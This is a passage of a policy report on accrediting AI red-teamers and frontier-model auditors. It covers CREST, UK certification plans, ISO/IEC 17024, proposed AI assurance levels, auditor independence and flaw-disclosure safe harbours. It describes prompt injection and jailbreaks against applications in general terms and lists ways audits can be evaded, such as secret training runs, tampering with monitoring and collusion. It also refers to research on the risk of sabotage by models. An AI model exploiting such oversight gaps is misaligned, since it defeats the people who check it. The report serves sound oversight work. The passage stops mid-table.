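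The descriptions also mention no examination or practical test. CREST's general rule on individuals suggests that a firm submits evidence of its testers' experience and qualifications, which CREST's reviewers then judge. If so, the status is more credible than a firm's own claim, because an outsider has examined the evidence. But a firm could apparently gain it without an assessor watching its staff attack a model.

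At the launch, Tim Reed, technical director of the British security firm Sentrium, said his company intended to apply. As of late November 2026, CREST does not appear to have named any firm that holds the accreditation.

### Which kinds of AI testing the August standard covers

The standard is meant for **attacks on applications**. It covers the whole of a system built on generative AI: prompts, the documents a model can look up, its memory, its tools, and other software that acts on its output. In the earlier example of a bank's assistant, a tester would trace a hidden instruction from an uploaded file through the model to the tool that reads accounts, and then see what the bank's other systems do with the result.

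The penetration-testing prerequisite makes sense for this work. Suppose the assistant writes database queries, and the database runs them without checking them. An attacker might need only a simple trick to get the model to write a harmful query, since most of the damage comes from an ordinary software flaw that a jailbreak specialist could easily miss.

**Safeguard testing** is only partly covered. A jailbreak that makes a bank's assistant reveal another customer's balance is a security failure, and an accredited firm should look for it. A jailbreak that makes a frontier model explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen doesn't give access to any protected system or data. The public descriptions refer to security risks in applications, products and business processes, but they don't mention this kind of misuse or the scientific knowledge a tester needs to assess the model's answer. A security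 firm might be very good at getting the answer but unable to tell whether it would work.

Those descriptions do not cover the measurement of dangerous capabilities. A penetration tester looks for faults that the client can repair, whereas a capability evaluator estimates the most that a model can do. Accreditors of penetration testers therefore have no reason to check whether an evaluator gave the model good enough tools and enough time. The two jobs overlap in cybersecurity. Penetration testers can judge whether a model's attack would work against a defended target, and could help write more realistic tasks than capture-the-flag puzzles, but designing a valid measurement from those tasks is a different skill.

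**Audits of a developer's safety practices** are also outside the standard. CREST examines the testing firm's governance, not the developer's. A security company with Responsible AI Use status has shown how it manages its own AI tools, but that is not evidence of how its client decides whether a model is safe to release.

CREST's announced plans would not fill these gaps. Before the August launch, CREST said it was also preparing AI rules for firms that monitor networks, respond to incidents, study attackers or imitate them in tests. All of these rules concern how security firms use AI in their own services.

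### Objections and CREST's replies

#### The firms pay the body that approves them

CREST represents the companies it accredits and collects fees from them. Counter Terror Business' *CREST* describes it as an accreditation and certification body and a trade association. Members also help set the requirements. Small elected groups steer each type of service under CREST's *Focus Groups Terms of Reference* (2025), and an AI Working Group developed the AI standards with the industry. Simpson (2026), announcing the July products for CREST, offered the first firms to gain accreditation a chance to shape how AI assurance develops.

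Sentrium is a good example of how close the relationship can be. King (2025), in *Introducing the new CREST Penetration Testing Accreditation Standard*, reports that Reed worked closely with CREST on its penetration-testing standard, and presents this as proof of the company's expertise. Reed then publicly welcomed the August standard, which builds on that accreditation and which his company hopes to meet. None of this is improper, and a standard written without working testers, who know what good testing looks like, would probably be worse. But firms that help write a standard have an incentive to set it at a level they can already reach.

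CREST replies that an independent assessment with consequences is better than a promise. Its chief executive, Nick Benson, told Infosecurity Magazine that the July accreditation, unlike a voluntary agreement, is tied to CREST's complaints and disciplinary processes. The point is fair but limited, because it compares accreditation only with voluntary agreements, which provide almost no assurance.

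CREST's fees are a weak objection, because accreditation bodies in the international system also charge the organisations they assess. Oversight is a more serious problem, because UKAS is overseen more strictly than an industry body, and CHECK firms answer to a government agency that sells no tests. CREST could meet much of the objection by publishing how many applicants fail and why. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether free resubmission helps good firms fix their paperwork or lets nearly everyone through eventually.

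#### A checklist will date quickly

New attacks on language models appear constantly, so a list of required tests could be out of date before the first firm passes. Simpson describes CREST's August requirements as "technology-agnostic", meaning they don't depend on a particular kind of AI system. CREST also says the standards will keep changing as the technology and its risks change, according to IoT Insider.

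General requirements last longer than specific ones, but they are easier to satisfy on paper. A rule that a firm must have a process for identifying AI-specific risks will still make sense in five years, but a mediocre firm can meet it with a well-written document. Requiring firms to try a particular attack is easy to check but may soon be useless.

CHECK partly avoids this problem by requiring web testers to cover the OWASP Top 10, a public list of common security risks, without copying the list into the standard. The testers' work therefore changes whenever OWASP revises the list. OWASP also maintains a list for applications built on language models, which an AI standard could use in the same way. The NCSC reviews the CHECK standard once a year, which is quick for a standard but slow compared with the pace of new jailbreaks. An assessor could cover the remaining gap by asking a firm which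 new attacks it has adopted in the last three months and how it learned of them, which a firm with real expertise should find easy to answer.

#### The prerequisite shuts out AI specialists

A firm that wants the August accreditation must already hold CREST's penetration-testing accreditation or apply for both together. This is no obstacle for an established security company, but a small group that only jailbreaks models would have to build, document and pay to accredit a penetration-testing service it may never sell.

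CREST accepts applications from firms that are not yet members, as Compare the Cloud reported, and runs a staged route for less mature companies, with levels called Pathway and Pathway+. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *CREST introduces a staged pathway for advancement to globally-recognised CREST cybersecurity accreditation*, firms have two years to reach full accreditation from Pathway+ and four years from Pathway. That timetable may suit a new security company, but four years is a very long time in AI testing. The route also still leads to penetration testing, so it only gives AI testing specialists more time to learn a second discipline.

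A more practical option is for specialists to work under an accredited firm. CREST allows contractors on its tests if they agree in writing to follow the firm's approved procedures. A security company could bring in two jailbreak experts for a chatbot test while its own staff attacked the surrounding software, which might well produce a better test than either could alone. However, the specialists would gain no status of their own, and the security company would keep the client. CHECK is stricter, since a contractor would also need clearance and a professional title, and could not do CHECK work for another company.

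The exclusion matters little to METR and Apollo Research if the accreditation remains a mark for firms that test the security of AI applications, because they do not do that work. They would lose a great deal if a government or a large developer began to require it for all AI testing, since the requirement would admit security firms with no record of measuring dangerous capabilities and exclude the organisations that specialise in measuring them.

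## Certifying individual testers before firms

CREST and CHECK approve firms, but the British government thinks it is too early to do the same for AI assurance, which means evaluating whether AI systems are trustworthy. It would rather build a profession first. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) makes this argument most fully. Two months earlier, *Going pro?* (2025), a discussion paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, had set out options for professionalising the field. The government's main example is auditing, but the idea also applies to red teaming, which Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* (2025) lists as an AI assurance practice.

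Certifying individuals first is attractive for AI testing because many providers are small and depend on the skill of their staff. An accreditor that approved a firm of six people would mostly be approving those six, and would have to reassess the firm if two of them left. A tester keeps a personal certificate when changing jobs.

### People, processes or firms

The UK government compared three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance: approving the people who do it, the processes they use, or the firms that employ them.

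People could earn a professional certificate or join a register, whose operator would judge their existing skills, knowledge and experience against professional standards. The government expects this to help firms show that they employ qualified staff, and to give newcomers a recognised way into the profession. It admits that the profession also needs courses and qualifications, and is hard to separate from data science, cybersecurity and privacy work. It therefore wants a code of ethics and a skills framework before anyone sets up a regulated professional body.

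Process certification would approve a particular procedure, such as a bias audit or a performance test. It could make services more consistent and, because it rests on international standards, help British firms sell abroad. But the UK government expects it to be slow and expensive, citing a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria in which certification took six months to a year on average and many firms opted out because of the cost. AI assurance firms also combine procedures differently for each client, and would find it harder to update a procedure once it was certified.

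One of the government's objections is that certifying processes "may risk inferring consensus where it does not exist". For example, experts have not settled whether a partial answer counts as a successful jailbreak, so testing firms can still choose. If a certifier approved one firm's procedure, buyers would reasonably assume that experts had settled the question.

The UK government argues that assurance services vary too much for firms to be accredited against one general set of requirements, and that accreditors have few standards to work from. It suggests that the most feasible near-term step is accredited certification of firms' management systems, which would check that a firm runs its services consistently.

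The warning about consensus also applies to personal certificates, though the government does not acknowledge this. An examiner cannot mark a candidate's jailbreak if the field disagrees about what a jailbreak is. According to Computer Weekly, the Ada Lovelace Institute itself said that using market incentives to professionalise the field would require shared definitions and practices. Certifying people is still easier in one respect. Experts can probably agree that testers should get permission before attacking a live system, or should report failed attempts as well as successful ones, long before they agree on how to measure a model's resistance to attack. A certificate in safe conduct and honest reporting therefore seems feasible now, while one in attack skill faces much the same difficulty as process certification.

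### The government's evidence

The UK government counts over 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which employed about 12,500 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It says this contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall, which would require growth of about 30% a year for eleven years. BCS reports that Sue Daley of the trade body techUK spoke of sixfold growth over a decade, or about 20% a year, when the government launched its consortium on the profession. Either forecast explains the government's interest in the market, but neither is evidence for certifying people before firms. The present figures are a slight argument against it, since the market has about 24 workers for every company and a scheme for individuals might have far more applicants to assess.

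Drawing on research with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK government reports that AI auditors need to understand risks, regulation, ethics and the sector they work in. They also need to judge a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Governance auditors need more leadership and strategy skills, while technical assessors need deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. Firms mostly train auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive and have little practical use. Existing occupational standards include many of the necessary skills, but they don't mention AI audit or specify which combination an auditor needs.

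These findings are good evidence of a training gap, at least among auditors. They are weaker evidence for a single professional certificate, because few people could have all of those skills. Few people could have all the skills needed for red teaming either. The firm is responsible for putting the right people together for each job.

The government also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. This is a problem with methods, so although a well-qualified auditor might notice a bad metric, checking the metrics directly would be more reliable.

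The roadmap's last piece of evidence is now out of date. In September 2025 the UK government wrote that no existing certificate in AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for PECB, dated 3 November, includes the ISO/IEC 42001 auditor certificate and another for people who set up AI management systems. A second certifier, TRECCERT, says that the American accreditation body ANAB has accredited its equivalent certificates.

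None of these certificates covers attacking or testing a model, and no accredited certificate for AI red teamers appears to exist. Certifiers gained accreditation for management-system roles first, probably because they could adapt certificates they already offered. PECB's schedule also covers the same two roles for information security and quality management.

### The BCS-led consortium

In June 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, for an initial term of one year, to lay the foundations of the profession. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads the consortium, and Emma McGuigan, a technologist and BCS fellow, chairs it. According to BCS, the other founding members are UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Chartered Quality Institute, along with two independent experts: the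 computer scientist Wendy Hall and Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium.

According to BCS, the consortium's main products in that year should be a skills and competencies framework and a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registering people who follow the code. The consortium will also set out the information that assurance providers need from clients, and make recommendations on data standards, recognition abroad and the future of the profession. It has not yet decided whether members of the profession should hold certificates or join a register.

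techUK's *One year on* (2026), an announcement for a meeting on 28 September, said that work on the code and the skills framework was under way and that the sector still had no agreed competency framework. As of late November, BCS does not appear to have published a draft of the code or the skills framework, so progress is hard to judge from outside.

AI red teamers may have to wait longer than auditors for certification. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) names AI auditing as the likely starting point. No founding member of the consortium specialises in attacking AI systems, although it also has observers and an industry advisory group, which techUK leads. Without testers involved, the drafters could easily produce a framework that covers governance in detail but adversarial testing only briefly.

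As a professional body, BCS has relevant experience and is a sensible choice to lead the work, but it also has an interest in the result and is unlikely to conclude that the field doesn't need a profession. In its policy recommendations, BCS asks the government to require professional registration for AI practitioners, ideally with chartered status, and it says that its recommendations feature throughout the roadmap.

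### What makes a personal certificate credible

ISO/IEC 17024, which had a new edition in March 2026, sets requirements for organisations that certify people. The standard defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results". For a red teamer, that means being able to find weaknesses as well as name types of attack.

A credible certificate starts with a job analysis. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17024, quoted in *Job Task Analysis* (Beckles, 2018), required the certifier to identify the tasks that make up a job and the competence each task needs. The certifier then uses the analysis to confirm what the examination should contain and how often people should recertify. The revision keeps these core ideas and makes them more explicit, according to *The New ISO/IEC 17024 and the Future of Competence Certification of Persons* (Anastasopoulos, 2026), a presentation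 for an American accreditation body.

A job analysis for AI red teaming would probably show that it is several jobs, because attacking a bank's AI assistant and judging a model's answers about pathogens require different knowledge. A certifier could set one examination on the tasks these jobs share, such as agreeing limits with the client and keeping good records, and then offer a separate certificate for each specialism. This fits the standard, under which every personal certificate covers particular jobs or functions.

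The examination must measure the right thing consistently. ISO/IEC's April 2025 draft defines reliability as the consistency of scores across times, places, versions of the examination and examiners. Consistency is difficult for AI examinations because developers keep changing their models, so a candidate who sits the examination in March may face an easier target than one who sits it in June. The certifier can freeze a copy of the model, but working attacks on that copy may then circulate among candidates, so the certifier would need a supply of new targets of similar difficulty.

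Certifiers of red teamers will also be tempted to use an AI grader, since each candidate may produce hundreds of exchanges with a model. The draft allows this if subject experts validate the results, people oversee the system, and the certifier tells candidates that AI is used in grading.

Training needs to be separate from certification, because a company that sells a course has a reason to pass the people who took it. ISO/IEC's draft lets one company do both but treats the combination as a threat to impartiality. The company may not imply that its course makes certification easier or cheaper, or insist on its own course where an equivalent exists. Its trainers may not examine their own students unless it can show how it controls the conflict. Anastasopoulos describes the new approach to separating trainers from examiners as based on evidence instead of rules. That may suit a field with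 few qualified examiners, but outsiders will find it harder to check than a simple ban.

Certified testers must periodically show that they are still competent. ISO/IEC's draft lets each certification scheme set the interval, which should probably be short for AI attack techniques.

Buyers will see certificates issued under the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17024 for some time. PECB's schedule still refers to that edition, and Melconian (2026), in *ISO/IEC 17024:2026*, reports that ANAB has given the certifiers it accredits until March 2029 to move to the new one.

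### A red-teaming certificate on sale

Learn Prompting's *AI Red Teaming* is the sales page for AIRTP+, a certificate aimed at experienced security and AI safety specialists. The training company has relevant experience because it also organises HackAPrompt, a large competition in attacking language models.

| Requirement | ISO/IEC 17024 | AIRTP+ sales page |
|---|---|---|
| Job analysis | The examination follows from the tasks of the job | Describes none |
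| Examination | The certifier has evidence that it measures competence | Promises practical work on real models but gives no pass mark |
| Separation from training | The certifier controls the conflict and can show how | The company both trains and certifies, and recommends its own courses as preparation |
| Recertification | Certified people show continued competence | Valid for one year; the company encourages people to take its own education modules |

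The one-year validity is sensible for such a fast-moving subject. The lack of a pass mark matters more, partly because candidates get one free retake. If a weak candidate has a 30% chance of passing on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, a retake raises the overall chance of passing to 51%. Many respectable exams allow retakes, but their operators should know roughly how often weak candidates pass.

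Learn Prompting also tells customers that the badge will show recruiters they are "in the top 1%" of AI red-teaming experts. Nothing on the page supports this, and passing an exam can't establish that ranking unless the organiser knows how everyone else would have done.

The company may have done a job analysis without advertising it, and the page mentions no accreditation that would oblige it to meet the standard. But according to Anastasopoulos, certifiers should publish each certificate's scope, prerequisites, assessments and recertification criteria under the revised standard. An employer can reasonably ask any seller for this information. Until the company provides it, AIRTP+ is better evidence that a tester has studied the subject than that the tester is competent.

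### Professional titles in cybersecurity

The UK government's main model for a new profession is the UK Cyber Security Council, which awards professional titles, up to chartered level, in specialisms that include security testing. Its Standard of Professional Competence and Commitment is the framework for judging applicants, and the government says it helps employers see what a good professional looks like.

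CHECK's switch from examinations to these titles gives it less direct evidence that testers can break into a client's systems. A practical examination provides that evidence, though only for particular problems on a particular day. A title reflects a wider judgement of someone's competence and professional commitment, so it should be a better guide to how they will treat a client's systems. An AI scheme that copied the titles without a practical test could register testers who are responsible but only mediocre at attacking systems.

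The history of CHECK also doesn't support building a profession before approving firms. The NCSC was already approving companies, and requiring their testers to pass examinations, when it adopted the Council's titles. CHECK's requirement for qualified staff gave penetration testers a strong reason to obtain the titles. AI red teamers have no comparable reason to join a voluntary register unless the government or large buyers start asking for registered testers.

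### Certified people and badly designed tests

The main objection to certifying people first is that a team of certified testers can still run an unsafe or badly designed test. Suppose a firm sends four certified testers to attack an AI agent that can write and run code. The firm allows three days for work that needs two weeks, lets the client choose what counts as a success, and provides a test environment with an open connection to the internet. Even if the testers are excellent, the agent could attack an outside company and the final report could mislead the buyer. The firm made those decisions, and the testers' certificates don't cover them.

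Supporters can reply that a professional has a duty to refuse such a job. A code of ethics would at least give testers something to cite when they object. But the consortium's code will be voluntary, and an employee who refuses work may lose a salary, while leaving the register has little consequence. A code would have more force if buyers insisted on registered testers, because a tester who broke it could then lose work.

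The better reply is that personal certificates were never meant to be the only check. The UK government itself suggests management system certification for firms, and whoever assesses a firm must judge its staff. An agreed competence standard for testers would make that assessment quicker and more consistent. That is a good reason to have personal certificates, but a weak reason to delay certifying firms until those certificates exist, because an assessor can already check whether a firm isolates its test environments, gives testers enough time and has someone review their reports.

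An AI scheme could compromise by adapting CHECK's rule that a named team leader answers for each test. It could begin by examining the people who lead tests, while also assessing their firms' containment and review procedures. Most of the workforce would be uncertified at first, but each test would have a qualified person in charge with the authority to stop it.

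## A dedicated accreditation for auditors of frontier AI

People who want a dedicated scheme for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, start from the problem that much of the evidence about these systems is private, such as unreleased models, safety documents and records of who approved a release. A certified team leader has the authority to stop a dangerous test but still can't inspect a model that the developer never mentioned. On this view, an auditor needs deep access to private evidence and the expertise to interpret it, and the schemes for laboratories, certifiers and penetration testers don't examine whether an auditor can handle that access or interpret the evidence.

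Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for a dedicated accreditation. They propose audits of the whole company, mainly to avoid what they call an abstraction error, in which an auditor correctly assesses one part of a company and readers assume the result applies to the rest.

For example, a laboratory might find that a public chatbot refuses nearly all harmful requests, but the developer's own engineers may be using a version with fewer safeguards and wider access to company systems. The servers that store the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, may also be less protected than the chatbot, so a thief could copy the model and run it without any safeguards. The finding may also be out of date within days if the developer connects the chatbot to a new tool or loosens a filter.

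This is a strong argument for auditing companies but a weaker one for creating a new accreditor, because the international system can add specialist rules to a general standard, as it has for laboratories that evaluate security products. The better argument for a separate scheme is speed. Brundage and colleagues note that standards usually take years to revise, while AI capabilities can change within months. They would keep the goals of an audit fixed and let the methods change, though they accept that loose rules let developers choose a lenient auditor.

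### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's own claims and can conclude more about the company as a whole.

| Level | Typical length | Access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take sophisticated prompting to bring out; anything the company hides |
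| 2: moderate | Months | Some access to model internals; samples of logs; decision records; staff interviews | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in records outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years | All models, training data and decisions, with continuous monitoring | The company has made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring or hardware; collusion |
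| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most at present. At level 1 the auditor takes most company statements on trust, and Brundage and colleagues admit that some other fields would not call this an audit. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first examples. At level 2 the auditor repeats some of the company's tests, checks that customers are using the same model, and compares written policies with what staff say happens. These checks could catch a company that published only its favourable results, but probably not one that set out to deceive the auditor.

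Their cost estimates, which they call highly uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1 and $1 million or more for level 2. Levels 3 and 4 might cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year if developers and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets.

Some current testing does not even meet level 1. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

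The levels also describe access and effort, not whether the tests are valid. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the settings tested. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use valid tests, but a reader could not tell from the level alone whether an auditor had done so.

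### The accreditation proposal

Brundage and colleagues expect accredited organisations to carry out the audits starting at level 2. Under their proposal, individuals would first earn a basic certificate covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics. They could then add endorsements in specialties such as capability evaluation, information security, biosecurity, alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended) and control (safeguards meant to work even if the model doesn't pursue those aims).

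Organisations could gain accreditation based on their certified staff and quality management systems. Governments might require accreditation when they buy AI services. People without certificates could still take limited roles, such as technical analysis. The proposal also includes extra training for academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills and fewer ties to developers than most people in the field.

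A lead auditor would be responsible for the whole audit and hire specialists for parts of it. For example, an accountancy firm could examine how a company approves releases, while SecureBio tested the model's knowledge of pathogens and a security company attacked the servers. This would suit specialists better than CREST's arrangement, because SecureBio would not have to build a penetration-testing service first.

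The proposal doesn't settle how candidates would prove their skill. They might sit a written examination, attack a real model or submit past audits, and those would be very different qualifications. An organisation could also have certified staff and good procedures even if nobody had checked any of its audits.

That check would come from a second institution, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The United States created the PCAOB to oversee the auditors of listed companies after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. The AI version would be a non-profit that sets standards, subject to final government approval. It would also inspect audits and could fine auditors or revoke their accreditation.

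One possible way to inspect an auditor is to have a second auditor repeat its audit with the same access. If their findings conflict, at least one has made a mistake that a review of staff certificates would not reveal. But the developer would have to open its systems twice, and the method would miss mistakes caused by a bad test that both auditors use.

It is also unclear who would accredit auditors. Brundage and colleagues ask "the AI evaluation ecosystem" to establish the accreditation programme, but they give the oversight body power to accredit and don't explain how the two would relate. If evaluators ran the programme, it would have the same problem as CREST, where firms help write the requirements they must meet. The paper's authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would all be obvious applicants for accreditation.

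To guard against this, the paper proposes three safeguards for the oversight body: varied funding, many board members from outside both AI and auditing, and several governments with the power to appoint and remove board members. These are sensible but would take a long time to negotiate. Until then, according to the paper, customers, investors and insurers would put pressure on developers and auditors.

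### Steps taken since the proposal

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the institute most closely associated with the proposal, launched publicly alongside the paper. Its co-founder Miles Brundage, who previously led policy research at OpenAI, describes it in *The Launch of AVERI* as a think tank that aims to make frontier auditing effective and universal. AVERI has raised $7.5 million from funders that include the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) and employees of AI developers, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. It would therefore have to manage these funding ties if it ever accredited auditors.

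By September 2026 AVERI had a director of standards, Patricia Paskov, who co-wrote the paper. As of late November, AVERI does not appear to have opened an accreditation programme or named an organisation to run one. California has meanwhile taken a different route by legislating for state-authorised verifiers.

AVERI also helped found the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group whose AEF-1 standard recommends minimum operating conditions for evaluations. Evaluators who adopt AEF-1 disclose the conditions of their work and their conflicts of interest. Outsiders know that SecureBio had only four days with Astra because SecureBio disclosed it under AEF-1, which states that an evaluator often needs at least 20 days. But adopting AEF-1 is voluntary, and the standard does not assess evaluators' skill.

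AIUC, two of whose staff co-wrote the paper, accredits auditors for a different kind of audit. Its AIUC-1 standard covers AI agents that businesses deploy, such as customer-service agents. The American accountancy firm Sensiba (2026) announced in November that it had gained full accreditation after AIUC watched it audit the AI company Cresta.

An accreditor can therefore watch an AI audit before approving the auditor. But under AIUC-1, the auditor reviews code, settings and logs, while AIUC runs the technical tests, which include thousands of adversarial prompts. Sensiba's accreditation is evidence that it can do this review, but it doesn't show whether Sensiba can attack an AI system.

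### Who chooses, pays and admits the auditor

Developers generally choose their outside evaluators, often pay them, and control their access to unreleased models. An evaluator who writes a harsh report may lose the next contract. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

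Accreditation alone may not help much. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares paid AI auditors to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans and could go to another agency if one refused its top rating. The agencies had government certification but still had a strong reason to please their customers.

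Brundage and colleagues want to prohibit payment that depends on results, standardise contracts, separate auditing from consulting, and keep auditors from relying too heavily on one client. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm that earned equal fees from every client would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%, and eleven to stay below 10%. The paper lists seven leading developers with safety policies, so a firm that audited only those developers would need all seven as clients to meet even the 15% limit. Brundage and colleagues concede that frontier AI may need a higher threshold.

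A more thorough remedy is to stop developers paying their auditors directly. Brundage and colleagues would require another source of funding at level 3. One option is an industry levy, which need not be large, since ten level 2 audits a year would cost about $10 million at their lower estimate. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators, and that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. The federation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single institution for accreditation and funding. Combining them makes sense because whoever holds the pool could also choose the auditor and end the shopping that Scholl describes.

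Insurers could pay instead, and they have good reason to want accurate estimates of risk. But an insurer's losses are capped by the policy limit, so it has less reason to worry about a catastrophe that far exceeds that limit. Brundage and colleagues think insurance suits the operational risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. They recommend research into payment models instead of choosing one, and want progress by the end of 2026.

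Auditors that rely on AI companies for access have a conflict of interest under any payment model. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations.

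In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. They may therefore see far more than SecureBio did, but Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, which gives it a commercial interest in Anthropic's success. Accreditors who followed Brundage and colleagues would have to question that arrangement, because Brundage and colleagues want a strict boundary between audits and other work.

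On access, they propose that auditors report what a developer refused to show them and draw an unfavourable conclusion if the developer had no good reason to refuse. An accreditor could go further and require its members to turn down work that allows less than a minimum period of testing. A developer could then no longer find another accredited auditor to do the work in four days, though it could still hire an unaccredited one unless the law or its customers required accreditation.

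Auditors also need employees to speak freely, since staff interviews are part of the evidence from level 1 upwards. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of them says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and an accreditor can do little about that.

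### How developers describe outside assessment

Developers have a more modest role in mind for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes practice among the Forum's member companies and sets out three uses for outside assessors. They can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, test the model by independent methods, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks.

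Only the first two resemble an audit, and the third can conflict with them. If a biosecurity firm helps a developer design its tests and later reviews whether those tests were adequate, it is judging its own work. Brundage and colleagues would separate the two jobs, whereas the Frontier Model Forum says developers may combine the three uses as circumstances require.

The two accounts also differ on how much control developers should have over the assessment. In the Forum's account, developers bring in assessors when, and in as much depth as, they think will be useful, and give them the minimum information necessary. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to widen their inquiry as they learn more, and at level 3 to examine anything they choose. The Forum also accepts that sufficiently independent internal staff can carry out some of the open-ended tests, while Brundage and colleagues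 say that internal auditors alone are not independent enough to provide credible assurance.

The Forum's caution is partly justified, because a leak of a model with weakened safeguards could be very harmful. The Forum therefore wants assessors to prove they can protect sensitive information before they receive it. With accreditation, assessors could prove this once instead of separately to each developer. Developers may find this part of the proposal the easiest to accept.

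### Protecting outside researchers without accrediting them

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) starts from a different shortage: AI mostly lacks the well-established channels that software security has for outsiders to report flaws. Someone who finds a dangerous flaw in a model may not know where to report it, and may risk a lawsuit or a suspended account for having looked.

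"In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough" proposes standard flaw reports and rules of conduct for researchers. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaws, and would promise not to punish people who test in good faith (a "safe harbour"). Shared infrastructure would send each report to everyone the flaw affects, because an attack on one company's model often works on another's.

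On this view, researchers don't need a credential, because a developer can check a reported flaw regardless of who found it. Accreditation matters more for reports that find no flaws.

Outside researchers can also find flaws that an accredited team misses, because there are many more of them. Suppose an accredited team has a 70% chance of finding a flaw, while each of 200 outside researchers has only a 1% chance. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one outsider finds it is about 87%. Real attempts overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but the Forum also accepts that the most dangerous attacks may be found only after release, when many different people probe a model.

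Some tests may work better without official access. Brundage and colleagues note that special treatment would spoil a test of whether a developer detects misuse across its accounts. The tester has to look like an ordinary customer, and may have to break the terms of use to do so.

Outsiders can usually test only what a company has released. They can't see whether the company followed its own release rules, or whether its engineers are using a more dangerous system internally. A lack of flaw reports is also weak evidence of safety, because nobody knows how hard anyone looked for flaws.

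The approaches would conflict if researchers needed accreditation to get legal protection. A student who found a serious jailbreak would then be worse off than before, and the developer might never hear about it. Brundage and colleagues instead want a safe harbour for good-faith testing under published rules, covering both lawsuits and account suspensions. However, they would make it conditional on following established best practices, which their oversight body might help to write. Lawmakers should base the protection on how researchers behave rather than on whether they hold a certificate.

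Developers could also use an accredited audit as a reason to turn other testers away. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned in September 2026 about capture and "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter that month suggesting that developers admit several evaluation groups, each with the same access as the company's own safety staff. That would make it harder for one accredited firm to become the only outside tester, but it would not help testers who belong to no group. Developers could help them by publishing testing permissions, opening a reporting channel and promising not to retaliate, none of which requires a new law or an accreditor.

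## Registration and authorisation by governments

Private accreditors can expel an auditor, but they can't stop it from selling audits or make a developer give anyone access to its systems. On one view, only public authority can set a standard that binds every provider and remove those that fail to meet it. A state can ban unregistered auditors from the market, fine a developer that avoids an audit, and demand access to a model.

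The argument about power is sound, but a government also has to identify incompetent auditors, and its legal powers help much less with that. A register that accepts everyone who fills in a form holds the whole market to a very low standard. The most important feature of each law is therefore whether anyone examines an auditor's competence or just records what the auditor declares.

### Three American state laws

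California's AB 1405 and SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, regulate auditors. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, regulates the developers who must hire them. Earlier drafts differed substantially, so the comparison below uses the enacted texts, as given in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

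| | AB 1405 (California) | SB 813 (California) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
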